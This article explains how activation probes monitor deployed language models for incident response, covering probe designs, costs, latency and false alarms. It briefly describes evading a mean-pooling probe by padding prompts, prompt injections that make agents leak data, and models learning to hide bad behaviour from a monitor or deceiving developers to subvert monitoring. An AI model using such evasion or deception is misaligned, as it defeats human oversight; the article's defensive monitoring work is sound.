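# Monitoring a deployed model's internal activations for incident response

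## What incident response means for a deployed AI model

Incident response is how an organisation detects that a computer system has failed or come under attack, limits the damage, works out what happened and makes the system reliable again. Security teams have done this for networks and servers for decades. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now need to do it for the models too. A deployed model can give a user dangerous instructions, delete files nobody asked it to touch, or produce garbled text after a bad software update.

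Responders usually begin with the text of the user's prompts, the model's replies and the log of any actions. Software can also read the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each word, as the model runs. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that uses these numbers to screen live traffic to the company's Claude models for dangerous requests. Incident response also requires explaining the failure and fixing it, and a monitor that detects bad requests well may not help with either.

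### The stages of a response

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard account of incident response. It is Revision 3 of Special Publication 800-61 from NIST, the US standards institute. It defines an event as anything observable that happens on a computing system, such as a login. An incident is an event that, without lawful authority, harms or is about to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information, or that breaks or threatens to break a law or a security policy.

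The 2012 edition of the guide presented incident response as a cycle, from preparation through detection and recovery to a review that informed the next round of preparation. Revision 3 drops the cycle, explaining that incidents in 2012 were fairly rare and teams usually finished with them in a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months, too long to wait before applying the lessons. Handling a live incident still involves recognisable stages, six of which matter for a deployed model.

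Detection comes first. NIST expects more events than people can read, so it advises teams to filter them with software and to tune their monitors until false positives (harmless cases flagged) and false negatives (harmful cases missed) reach acceptable levels. Triage is a quick review that checks whether there is an incident and estimates how severe and urgent it is. Nelson and colleagues warn against handling incidents in order of arrival, because there are never enough staff. Containment stops the incident from spreading, for instance by cutting an infected machine off from the network.

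Root-cause analysis then reconstructs the sequence of events to find the underlying weakness. Repair, which NIST divides into eradication and recovery, removes that weakness and restores service. Verification means checking the restored system before it goes back into use and monitoring it afterwards.

These stages overlap and can conflict. A team that lets an attacker continue for a while may gather better evidence, but the damage may also grow. Teams also don't always diagnose a fault before repairing the system, or base the repair on the diagnosis. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the serious incidents, but code changes made up only 7.6% of the fixes. On-call engineers preferred quicker fixes, such as rolling back to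 an earlier version.

### What changes when the failing part is a model

In its *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), the Japan AI Safety Institute, a government body, takes the position that the NIST stages still apply to AI but the measures within each stage have to change.

Finding the cause of an incident is harder with a language model than with ordinary software. In ordinary software, as Microsoft explains in its guidance *Incident response for AI*, a responder replays the failure, traces it to a defect in the code and patches it. The same input gives the same bad output every time. A language model's replies involve chance, so a prompt that produced something harmful today may produce something harmless tomorrow. There may also be no single defect, because the behaviour can arise from training data, later fine-tuning, the user's conversation and retrieved documents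 acting together. An investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without isolating one.

The same randomness makes it harder to verify a fix. Suppose a prompt triggers a failure once in every 1,000 runs on average. A developer who changes nothing and re-runs the prompt 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. It takes roughly 3,000 runs to bring that chance below 5%. Microsoft therefore recommends watch periods after a fix instead of a single test. It also makes fixes in steps: it blocks the known bad inputs within the first hour, widens the block over the next day, and only then changes the classifiers or the model itself.

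Detection has also been weaker for generative AI services. Chen and colleagues found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services. The false alarm rate was also higher, at 11.0% compared with 3.8%. Some of this is because the services are new. Nearly half of the AI services in the study were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other kinds of service.

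Legal definitions of an incident differ, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) show in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The EU AI Act's "serious incident" depends mainly on harm that has already happened. California's SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. If a monitor catches such deception before it causes harm, the developer could have to report it within 15 days in California but have no duty to report it under the EU's "serious incident" rule.

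Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, gathered practitioners' complaints from three NIST workshops and a literature review. These included a lack of direct visibility into the model and uncertainty about what to do once a monitor finds an anomaly. Reading the model's internal activations is meant to improve visibility, but it doesn't by itself provide a plan for responding to anomalies.

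### Activations, probes and text classifiers

A language model handles text as tokens, which are chunks about the size of a short word. Each token passes through a stack of layers, often dozens, and each layer does arithmetic on the results of the layer below. An activation is the list of numbers that one layer computes for one token, and it may be thousands of numbers long. After the last layer, the model converts its final list into a probability for every possible next token. The serving software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

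Certain patterns in these lists tend to go with concepts a person would recognise, such as a programming language or a request for a poison. A direction or unit that behaves like this is a feature. (Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a long list of features with only a few active at once.)

A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation and predicts a label such as "harmful". The simplest kind, which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested on Anthropic's models, multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

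score = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here the h's are the numbers in the activation, the w's are the weights, b is a constant and σ is the sigmoid function. In a simplified example, the activation has three numbers, the weights are 2, −1 and 0.5, and b is −1. For a suspicious prompt with activation (1.2, −0.4, 0.6), the sum is 2.4 + 0.4 + 0.3 − 1 = 2.1, which the sigmoid turns into a score of 0.89. For a harmless prompt with activation (0.1, 0.8, 0.4), the sum is −1.4 and the score is 0.20. A monitor that flags scores above 0.5 would flag only the suspicious prompt.

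The probe's weights come from labelled examples. Cunningham and colleagues used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building biological weapons, and training adjusted the weights until the probe's scores separated the two halves as well as possible. This doesn't change the main model. Because the main model computes the activations anyway, running the probe adds almost no computation.

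A text classifier is a separate model that reads prompts, replies or both. An exchange classifier is a text classifier that judges a reply together with the conversation that led to it. Running a second model adds to the cost of serving, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate the increase at around 25% when the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku filters Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But a text classifier needs only the transcript, while an internal monitor, meaning any monitor that reads activations, needs access to the model's internals.

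One reason to expect useful information in a model's activations is Anthropic's report that patterns reflecting something like "this seems harmful" appear in Claude's activations before it has produced a reply. Anthropic compares these patterns to gut intuitions, though the comparison is loose. A probe requires only that the activations computed while the model processes a prompt predict the label a careful human would give that prompt.

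### Misuse, misbehaviour and serving faults

Whether a failure leaves any such trace depends on the kind of failure. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) defines misuse as a user deliberately directing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. It distinguishes misuse from misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm its developer did not intend, and from mistakes, where the system causes harm without knowing. Misalignment and mistakes can be grouped as misbehaviour, because in both the problem is the model's conduct, and the user's request may have been ordinary. Serving faults are a separate category, in which the model is fine but the software that runs it is broken.

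Misuse is the most promising case for an internal monitor. The harmful request is in the prompt, and the model has to process it to comply, so the activations probably contain some trace of it. The exception is when someone splits a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces across many accounts, so that no single conversation contains the harm.

Whether activation monitoring can detect misbehaviour depends on what the model represents internally. If a model gives a false answer while its activations encode the true one, a probe could detect the mismatch. Shah and colleagues' example of a mistake is an agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line because it is unaware the line needs maintenance. Nothing in that agent's activations marks the action as wrong, because the agent lacks the relevant fact. They also define "knowing" very broadly, so that it includes a model whose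 training left it with an instinctive bias, or with something like a sincere belief that some harmful action is good. Such a model might cause serious harm with no internal conflict for a probe to detect.

Serving faults mostly arise outside the model's layers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced poor replies from Claude in August and early September 2025 to infrastructure bugs. According to InfoQ (2025), one was a compiler error in the step that narrows the choice to the most probable next tokens. That step comes after the last layer, so the activations behind a wrong token could be normal, and a probe might detect nothing until the model processed that token as input. A fault inside the layers would distort the activations directly, but a probe trained to recognise weapons requests would not necessarily respond to it. Catching it would take a monitor for abnormal activations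 or a good check on the servers.

Real incidents don't always fit a single category. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions agents that leak private information because of a prompt injection, an instruction that an outsider plants in material the model reads. The user is innocent, the outsider is malicious, and the model did something it should not have. An internal monitor might respond to the planted instruction, to the leak, or to neither.

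### What each stage asks of a monitor

| Stage | What a monitor would have to deliver |
|---|---|
| Detection | A score that separates failures from ordinary traffic, ideally while the conversation is still going on |
| Triage | A ranking by severity, with enough context for a person to dismiss false alarms quickly |
| Containment | A signal specific enough to stop one reply or one account and leave the rest of the service running |
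| Root-cause analysis | Evidence that a particular factor produced the behaviour |
| Repair | A target for a change that removes the failure and leaves the model's other abilities alone |
| Verification | A check on the repair, over many runs, that played no part in making it |

An alarm only needs to correlate reliably with harmful requests. Suppose the harmful prompts in a probe's training data happen to use a lot of laboratory vocabulary, and the probe has mostly learned to detect that vocabulary. It still works as an alarm as long as real weapons requests use the same vocabulary and chemistry students don't trigger it too often, whether or not the vocabulary has anything to do with why the model complies. Even an imperfect alarm can help operators contain an incident more narrowly. The Japan AI Safety Institute points out that operators who can halt an AI system but cannot observe it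 end up with overly broad shutdowns.

That same probe would be a poor guide to the cause. A feature that is active during a failure may have produced the behaviour, but it may equally be a by-product, or both may result from something earlier in the prompt. To tell these apart, an investigator has to intervene. For example, they can add or remove the feature's direction in the activations (steering) and see whether the behaviour changes, or re-run the model from a chosen point in the transcript, often after editing it (resampling). This may still not give responders the underlying or systemic causes that NIST asks for. Learning that a direction made the model lie, for instance, doesn't explain why training gave it that tendency.

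Diagnosis also needs records. Ezell and colleagues ask developers to keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools. Anthropic notes that activations are normally discarded after use. Storing them all would be expensive. For an illustrative model with 80 layers and 5,000 numbers per activation, at two bytes a number, a 10,000-token conversation produces 8 gigabytes of activations, while its text takes up a few dozen kilobytes. Developers can usually keep the text and the exact version of the model, then recompute the activations later. Re-running the conversation on healthy servers won't reproduce a serving fault, but a normal result is a strong hint that the software was to blame. Recomputing also requires the text to have been kept, and Microsoft notes that strong privacy defaults often mean minimal logging and short retention.

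Repair requires a change that works and does little collateral damage, but the change need not be to the model. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) presents a system that checks after an agent's actions whether something has gone wrong, such as the agent copying a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. In that case, the agent deletes the copy, and the system writes a rule to block similar plans in future. Across three types of agent, the system detected more than 90% of incidents, and its clean-ups and its attempts to prevent a repeat each succeeded more than 95% of the time. It reads no activations, and nobody has to learn why the agent made the bad plan. This is good evidence that some repairs don't need a diagnosis, at least where a rule can describe the bad behaviour.

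Some incidents require developers to change the model itself. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests rolling back to a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) known to be safe, but this also loses any improvements made since. Retraining can be more targeted, but Cunningham and colleagues list its drawbacks when the purpose is to build safety into the main model: possible side effects on performance, less freedom to patch, and more complexity in an already complex training process.

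If developers respond to an incident by retraining the model until a probe on its activations stops flagging the behaviour, they may have removed the behaviour or only the signal the probe detects. Shah and colleagues give this as a reason to avoid using a monitor as a training signal, since the model may learn to hide the bad behaviour instead of losing it. A probe used to guide the retraining is therefore unsuitable for checking whether it worked.

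## How a probe scores a conversation as it is written

A linear probe turns a single activation into a score. A conversation has hundreds of tokens, occasionally a million, and the people running the monitor need a single decision about the whole conversation, preferably before the user reads anything dangerous. Probe designs differ mainly in how they combine the token scores into that decision.

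### From a token to an alarm

Suppose a model has just picked the 200th token of its reply. To choose the 201st, it runs token 200 through its layers, which produces the activation that the probe reads. The probe computes its weighted sum, called the logit, from that activation. The sigmoid turns a logit of 0 into a score of 0.5. The monitoring software then combines the new logit with those of earlier tokens and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold.

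*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) shows token-by-token scoring by a probe that Reflection AI built to catch hacking requests to its Beam model. The score climbs from near zero over 19 consecutive tokens of one user's request, and the monitor flags the conversation at the first token whose score exceeds the threshold.

The model picks each token of its reply before it computes that token's activation, so the probe's score for a token always arrives slightly after the token. A server that sends out each token immediately is sending text that the probe hasn't scored yet. The probe can score every prompt token before the reply begins, however, because the model processes the whole prompt first.

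### Combining the token scores

Let hⱼ be the activation of the j-th token and zⱼ its logit, so that zⱼ = w·hⱼ + b, where w·hⱼ is shorthand for multiplying each number by its weight and adding up. The simplest way to judge a conversation of n tokens is mean pooling, which averages the logits:

logit = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ) / n

Averaging the logits across tokens prevents a single odd token from setting off an alarm, but it also dilutes real evidence. Suppose a harmful request takes up 20 tokens with logits of +4, and harmless tokens have logits of −2. In a 40-token prompt the average is +1, and a monitor with its threshold at 0 raises an alarm. In a 1,000-token prompt the average is −1.88, and the monitor does not. An attacker could get past this probe by adding a few pages of harmless text.

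The exponential moving average (EMA) probe, which Cunningham and colleagues proposed in their 2025 work on cheap classifiers, deals with dilution by letting old tokens fade. If sⱼ is the score of token j, then:

Eⱼ = α·sⱼ + (1 − α)·Eⱼ₋₁, starting from E₀ = 0

final score = the largest Eⱼ

With α set to 0.5, the newest token's score makes up half of the running average, the one before it a quarter, and so on. One token scoring 0.9 among zeros brings the average to 0.45, and a second in a row brings it to 0.675. With a threshold of 0.6, the monitor flags the pair but not the single token, however much harmless text surrounds them. But because the final score is the highest average reached, each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm.

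Mean pooling and the EMA both weight tokens purely by position. An attention probe learns which tokens deserve weight. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested several designs of this kind on prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, looking for requests for help with cyberattacks. A small neural network first turns each activation into a shorter list of numbers, yⱼ. The probe then applies two learned lists, q and v. The product q·yⱼ determines how much token j counts, and v·yⱼ is the evidence of harm it contributes:

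logit = Σⱼ e^(q·yⱼ) (v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ e^(q·yⱼ)

A probe normally has several of these q and v pairs, called heads, and adds up their outputs. It might look as though every new token forces the probe to recalculate all the earlier weights. Kramár and colleagues show that it doesn't. The software keeps only the running average A and the total weight Z for each head. When a token with weight e^s and evidence v arrives, it updates both:

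Z_new = Z + e^s

A_new = A + (e^s / Z_new)(v − A)

So the work per token stays constant no matter how long the conversation gets.

Attention probes can still miss a decisive token in a long prompt because the other tokens dilute its weight. Suppose the decisive token has a weight of e⁵, about 148, and every other token has a weight of 1. The decisive token then has 60% of the total weight in a 100-token prompt, but only 0.15% in a 100,000-token prompt. Kramár and colleagues found that the attention probe missed 88% of the attacks hidden in long prompts and raised no false alarms on long harmless ones. They describe its weakness on long prompts as overtriggering, which is the opposite of what their results show.

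Their MultiMax design drops the average altogether and takes the single highest value for each head h:

logit = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

Harmless padding can't lower a maximum. It can raise one, though, and two probes trained this way flagged 8% and 82% of long harmless prompts. The max of rolling means is a compromise. It takes the attention-weighted average over a window of ten tokens, slides the window along the prompt, and keeps the highest result:

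v̄ₜ = Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ, summing over the ten tokens that end at t

logit = maxₜ v̄ₜ

Here αⱼ is the attention weight of token j and vⱼ is its evidence. A decisive token now shares attention with nine neighbours instead of a million, and a stray token has to outweigh its neighbours to distort the score. Kramár and colleagues chose this design for their further experiments. Two of their other new designs had slightly lower test error, but the differences were not statistically significant. They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to try about 2,500 probe designs. It started from an attention probe and arrived at designs built on maximums. Because the designs were scored partly on long prompts, this result suggests that maximums help with length, but it is weak evidence about anything else.

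A maximum over the whole conversation can never fall, which is a drawback for live monitoring. If a user makes a harmful request and the model refuses, the operator would like the alarm to clear so that the refusal can go out. The Gemini study looked only at prompts, so this problem didn't arise. Alfano and colleagues wanted a score that can fall, so they used a small recurrent network, which keeps a memory of 128 numbers and updates it at every token. Training determines what stays in the memory.

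### Training on labels for whole exchanges

The examples used to train a probe usually have coarse labels. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a linear probe trained on all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 to detect conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A text classifier gave each exchange, the user's input plus the model's reply, a single label. An exchange that turns harmful in its last paragraph is therefore labelled "harmful" from its first word, but the probe has to give a sensible score at every token, before the rest of the exchange has been written.

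They made two changes to ordinary training. One was to average the logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

The monitor averages the probe's logits over a window of 16 tokens, so an outlier on one token shifts the average by only a sixteenth of its size, while a run of suspicious tokens raises it much more. Windows of around 16 tokens worked better than much shorter or longer ones.

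The other change was to the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible. If p is the probe's score at some position, the standard loss there is −ln(p) when the label is "harmful" and −ln(1 − p) when it is "harmless". *Constitutional Classifiers++* weights the positions unequally when adding these up:

weight at t = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / (the sum of e^(z̄/τ) over all positions)

The temperature τ controls how sharply the weighting favours high logits, and the team set it to 1. Most of the weight goes to the positions that the probe scores as most suspicious.

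Suppose two conversations share their first 100 tokens, in which a user asks how breweries keep fermentation tanks sterile. The next 20 tokens are about growing a dangerous pathogen in conversation A, which is labeled "harmful", and about yeast in conversation B, which is labeled "harmless". Each activation depends only on the text so far, so the activations over the shared opening are identical, and the probe has to give the opening the same scores in both conversations.

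With equal weights, the two labels pull those scores in opposite directions. At any position in the opening, the combined loss from A and B is −ln(p) − ln(1 − p). This is smallest at p = 0.5, where it equals 1.39, compared with 3.05 if the probe gives the opening a sensible score of 0.05. Training would therefore push the probe's scores for the opening about brewing toward 0.5.

Suppose the probe gives a smoothed logit of −3 to the opening and the yeast text, and +3 to the pathogen text, ignoring the blurring that the 16-token window causes where the topics meet. In A, each opening position has a weight proportional to e⁻³ (about 0.05), and each pathogen position has a weight proportional to e³ (about 20). The whole opening gets about 1% of A's weight, so the "harmful" label has little effect on how the probe learns to score it. In B, all the logits are equal, so the weight is spread evenly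 and the opening gets 83% of it. The probe therefore learns to score the opening mostly from B, where the label is right.

The weighting has to be asymmetric for this to work. If confident predictions in either direction got more weight, A's opening would be weighted heavily because the probe was correctly confident it was harmless, and training would push those scores up. The asymmetry also makes training penalise false alarms heavily. If one position in B rose to +3, it alone would get 77% of B's weight. This suits a live monitor, where one mistaken flag can cut off the rest of a harmless reply.

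Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested the two changes separately on recorded attacks. Each made the probe harder to get past, and using both worked best. At run time they replace the 16-token window with an exponential moving average so that the server has to store only one number per conversation instead of 16. They didn't try training with the moving average, so the probe runs under slightly different conditions from those it was trained under.

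One weakness is that the weights come from the probe's own logits, which are close to random when training starts. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) points out that a few meaningless high scores could then dominate early training. The report's solution is to weight positions equally until the probe's scores have spread out, then phase in the unequal weights.

Another approach is to improve the labels. Alfano and colleagues had a language model split each conversation into chunks, such as a single request or action, and label each chunk separately, which gave them over a million labelled chunks for training. They trained matching probes on chunk labels and on whole-conversation labels, and measured how well each ranked harmful requests above harmless ones at low false positive rates, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best score was 0.90 with chunk labels and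 0.65 with whole-conversation labels. On the easier question of whether a conversation contained any harm, whole-conversation labels did slightly better, at 0.96 against 0.95. For incident response, chunk labels seem worth the extra expense, because a responder who knows only that something in a 200,000-token session was harmful still has to search the session to find it. Their probe had a different architecture from Anthropic's, so the comparison doesn't show how much chunk labels would improve Anthropic's probe.

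### Why training on long prompts is expensive

Probes trained on short prompts can fail on long ones, so Kramár and colleagues trained an attention probe on long prompts. It did about as well as their best designs trained only on short prompts, and training it cost 22 times as much.

Training a probe on long prompts is slow because the software has to keep moving data. The standard training set has 3,175 prompts, and its short attack prompts are under 10,000 tokens each, so the software can load all the activations once and keep them in fast memory for all 1,000 training steps. A long prompt can reach a million tokens. With an illustrative 5,000 numbers per activation and two bytes per number, one layer's activations for such a prompt take 10 gigabytes. The full set then does not fit in the fast memory of Google's AI chips, so the chips have to wait while the software swaps activations in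 from slower memory. The researchers had to build a custom loading system to make this workable.

Anthropic ran into the same bottleneck with a probe that reads every layer, which multiplies the data. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found it faster to recompute the activations during training than to store and reload them. Kramár and colleagues recommend storing them on disk, which is reasonable for a probe that reads one layer. A 22-fold overhead may be acceptable for a single probe, but it adds up for a team that wants to compare thousands of designs or has to retrain its probes whenever the main model changes.

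### What a score costs

Running a finished probe is very cheap. *Constitutional Classifiers++* works through the example of a linear probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, taking it to have 46 layers with 4,096 numbers per activation. Each number needs one multiplication and one addition:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A text classifier has to run a whole model. A standard approximation is two operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists about 3.9 billion parameters for the 4B version, excluding the part that handles images, so a text classifier built on it needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe.

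The comparison with the main model matters more to whoever pays for the servers. By the same approximation, Gemma 3 27B performs about 54 billion operations per token. The text classifier adds around 15% to that and the probe adds 0.0007%. Alfano and colleagues give figures for more elaborate probes, which read a single layer of Beam, and for Kimi K3, a large open model that they used as a text classifier for comparison:

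| Monitor | Operations per token |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, all layers of Gemma 3 27B | 377,000 |
| Attention probe, one layer of Beam | 656,000 |
| Recurrent probe, one layer of Beam | 688,000 |
| Text classifier with 4 billion parameters | about 8 billion |
| Kimi K3 as a text classifier | about 208 billion |

The differences among the probes hardly matter at this scale, so a developer can choose among them based on accuracy. The approximation also slightly underestimates the computation the text classifiers need, because it leaves out the part that grows with the length of the conversation.

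Cunningham and colleagues (2025) tried two options in between. One retrains only the last layer of the main model as a classifier, which takes about 4% as much computation as the main model, by an illustrative estimate. The other adds a question to the end of the prompt, asking whether the text contains dangerous biology, and probes the activation at the last token. This takes about 3%, because the main model has to process the question.

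A second model takes up memory too. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) compared probes on a small Llama model with the common setup, where a separate guard model screens each prompt first. The whole system needed 6.5 to 7 gigabytes of GPU memory with probes, and 8 to 22.8 gigabytes with a guard model, depending on the guard.

### Three delays between harm and response

The speed of incident response depends on how long the server takes to compute the score, how many tokens the probe needs to reach a confident score, and how long it takes to act on the alarm. Operation counts don't measure these delays.

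The Anthropic and Google papers give only operation counts and relative compute, with no times in milliseconds. *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents software for probing live models, reports that a small neural-network probe takes about 0.16 milliseconds to process one activation. Eight of these probes running in line with the model added 1.28 milliseconds to each token, or 2.7% of the 47 milliseconds the model took to generate it. These tests did not use data-centre GPUs, where the proportions could be different. *ADTGuard* (2026), a more elaborate monitor that checks every token, added about 2.3 milliseconds per token on the open model Qwen3-8B. The *SingProbe Technical Report* gives a serving overhead below 0.5% for its probe.

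Getting the activations to the probe can take far longer than the probe's arithmetic. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) measured a tool that copies every layer's activations to the server's main memory. Even at one request per second, the first token took 10 to 15 times as long as normal to arrive, because each copy held up the model. A probe that stays on the GPU and reads one layer avoids most of this delay. A developer who adds a probe to a serving system without planning how it will get the activations could easily end up with a monitor that is too slow to use, even though the probe itself needs little compute.

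Alfano and colleagues made the most realistic measurements, running Beam on four GPUs with 64 simultaneous users and holding back each token until its score arrived. When the probe shared a GPU with the model, total output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth GPU cut the loss of output to 0.6%, but the operator is then paying for five GPUs instead of four, so output per GPU falls by about 20%. A large operator could perhaps share one scoring GPU among more models, but the benchmark didn't test this.

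The second delay comes from waiting for evidence. If the logits jump from −3 to +3 when a reply turns harmful, the average over the 16-token window doesn't rise above zero until the ninth harmful token. At 47 milliseconds per token, this takes about 0.4 seconds, hundreds of times longer than the arithmetic. A shorter window would reduce this delay but cause more false alarms.

Real conversations are messier, because the harm often emerges gradually. Alfano and colleagues compared the time of the first alarm with the first chunk labelled harmful in 2,828 harmful conversations, most of them long sessions with AI agents:

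| First alarm | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Before the first harmful chunk | 279 (10%) |
| During the first harmful chunk | 1,586 (56%) |
| After the first harmful chunk | 795 (28%) |
| Never | 168 (6%) |

Some of the early alarms may be false alarms that happened to occur in conversations that later turned harmful, and others may reflect harm that the labelling model missed. The late alarms are more worrying because in more than a quarter of these conversations, at least one harmful request or action was over before the monitor raised an alarm, and faster computing would not have changed that.

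The probe flags an attack earlier when the harm is already visible in the prompt. The same team replayed 1,282 recorded attacks that had succeeded against Beam. The probe caught 1,195 of them, including 1,171 before the answer began. For attacks like these, the operator can stop the reply before the user sees any of it.

The third delay depends on how the operator connects the monitor to the server. If the server holds back each token until its score arrives, as in the Beam benchmark, the token that triggers the alarm never reaches the user. But the user will already have received the harmful tokens that came just before it, while the average was still rising. An operator could hold back a longer stretch of text to cover these, but the reply would be visibly slower.

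A probe can also run separately while the reply goes out. This doesn't slow the user down, but the alarm may come after the text, and the probe has to keep up with the model. *Undercurrent* includes a test with a deliberately slow probe that takes 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice as long as the model takes to generate a token. Such a probe falls further behind with every token, and once its queue is full, the software has to discard activations or make the model wait. Discarding them leaves gaps in the monitoring, which an operator would need to know about when investigating an incident.

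An agent's actions matter more than its text, because a paragraph can be deleted from a chat window after it appears, but a command that wipes a database does its damage as soon as it runs. So it makes sense to hold each command until the probe has scored all its tokens, even if ordinary text is shown immediately. Sending flagged conversations to a second, slower classifier adds a further wait, but only for a small share of traffic.

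Probes are faster than separate text classifiers at monitoring replies, because a separate classifier has to wait for the text and then run at least one pass of its own. This advantage doesn't extend to prompts, since a small text classifier can read a prompt in parallel with the main model and so need not delay the first token either, as Cunningham and colleagues noted in 2025.

### Access to the activations

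Whoever runs the monitor needs access to the model's activations. The developer has it, and so does anyone who hosts an open-weight model on their own machines. A company that uses a closed model through an API normally receives only text, so it has to rely on text classifiers or on whatever monitoring the developer provides.

A probe is also tied to one set of model weights. Each of the probe's own weights applies to a particular position in the activation, and the 17th number in one model's activation has no relation to the 17th number in another's. The activations may also differ in length. Ant Group had to adapt its probe separately for each of the 29 open models it offers the probe for. Updating a model can cause a milder version of the same problem, so developers need to recheck their probes and may have to retrain them.

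A monitoring team can avoid both restrictions by running a smaller open model alongside the main one, feeding it the same transcript, and probing the smaller model's activations. This method needs only the text, and updating the main model doesn't change the probe's inputs unless the style of the conversations shifts.

Alfano and colleagues' experiments offer some support for the idea, although they didn't test it with a smaller model. The researchers replayed conversations from other models through Beam, so their probes always read Beam's activations. A probe trained on conversations from DeepSeek V4.1 scored 0.897 on Beam's own conversations, on the same scale as before, while one trained on Beam's conversations scored 0.926. So a probe on one model can learn from text that another model wrote, with a modest loss in score.

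Running a second model, however, gives up most of the reduction in computation. If the smaller model has 4 billion parameters, the monitor again needs about 8 billion operations per token. A probe that reads a middle layer could cut this roughly in half, since the software can skip the layers above it. The smaller model's activations reflect how that model processes the transcript, which may be enough when the harm is in the text, as it usually is with misuse. But they can't reveal a mismatch between the main model's answer and the main model's activations. A probe on the smaller model could detect a lie only if the smaller model could work out the truth.

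## Accuracy and false alarms compared with text classifiers

Probes add almost nothing to the cost of serving a model, but a response team also needs to know how many attacks the probes miss and how many false alarms they raise. In published tests, the best probes are about as accurate as text classifiers. They do better on some kinds of traffic and worse on others, and the gap depends a lot on whether the text classifier was trained for the task.

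### Rare harm and false alarms

Suppose a service handles one million exchanges a day, ten of them harmful, and its monitor catches 90% of harmful exchanges with a 0.1% false positive rate. Each day the monitor flags nine harmful exchanges and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each alarm, checking a day's alarms takes about 84 hours.

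In general, if π is the share of traffic that is harmful, D is the share of harmful exchanges the monitor catches and F is its false positive rate:

share of alarms that are real = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

In the example, 0.9% of alarms are real. Catching all ten harmful exchanges would barely change that share, whereas a false positive rate ten times lower would raise it to about 8%. The number of harmful exchanges in the traffic matters just as much. If 1,000 of the million exchanges were harmful, almost half of the same monitor's alarms would be real.

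It also takes a lot of harmless data to show that a monitor meets such a low rate. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the minimum number of independent harmless cases a developer needs to set a threshold and be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below a target α:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

A developer needs at least 59 harmless cases to set a threshold for a 5% false-alarm target, and about 3,000 for a 0.1% target. With only the minimum, the developer has to set the threshold at the highest score among those cases, which may be too high to catch much. Gao audited activation monitors on four benchmarks, one of which had only 23 suitable cases, too few to set any threshold.

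### The first comparisons

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on synthetic data to recognise conversations in which someone might come to significant harm. On real-world data unlike the training data, the probes did about as well as medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the same task, while using about a millionth of the computation. The workshop version of the study reports an average AUROC above 0.91 for the probes. AUROC is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

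A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable alarm. A monitor could give its highest scores to 1% of harmless cases, rank every harmful case just below them, and put all the other harmless cases at the bottom. Its AUROC would be 0.99, but at a 0.1% false positive rate it would catch nothing. Gao found a real example in a probe that predicted whether an AI agent would carry out an instruction planted by an attacker. The probe's AUROC on single runs was 0.92, but with the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker. This second test was harder than ranking single runs, because Gao ran each case ten times and counted a false alarm in any safe run.

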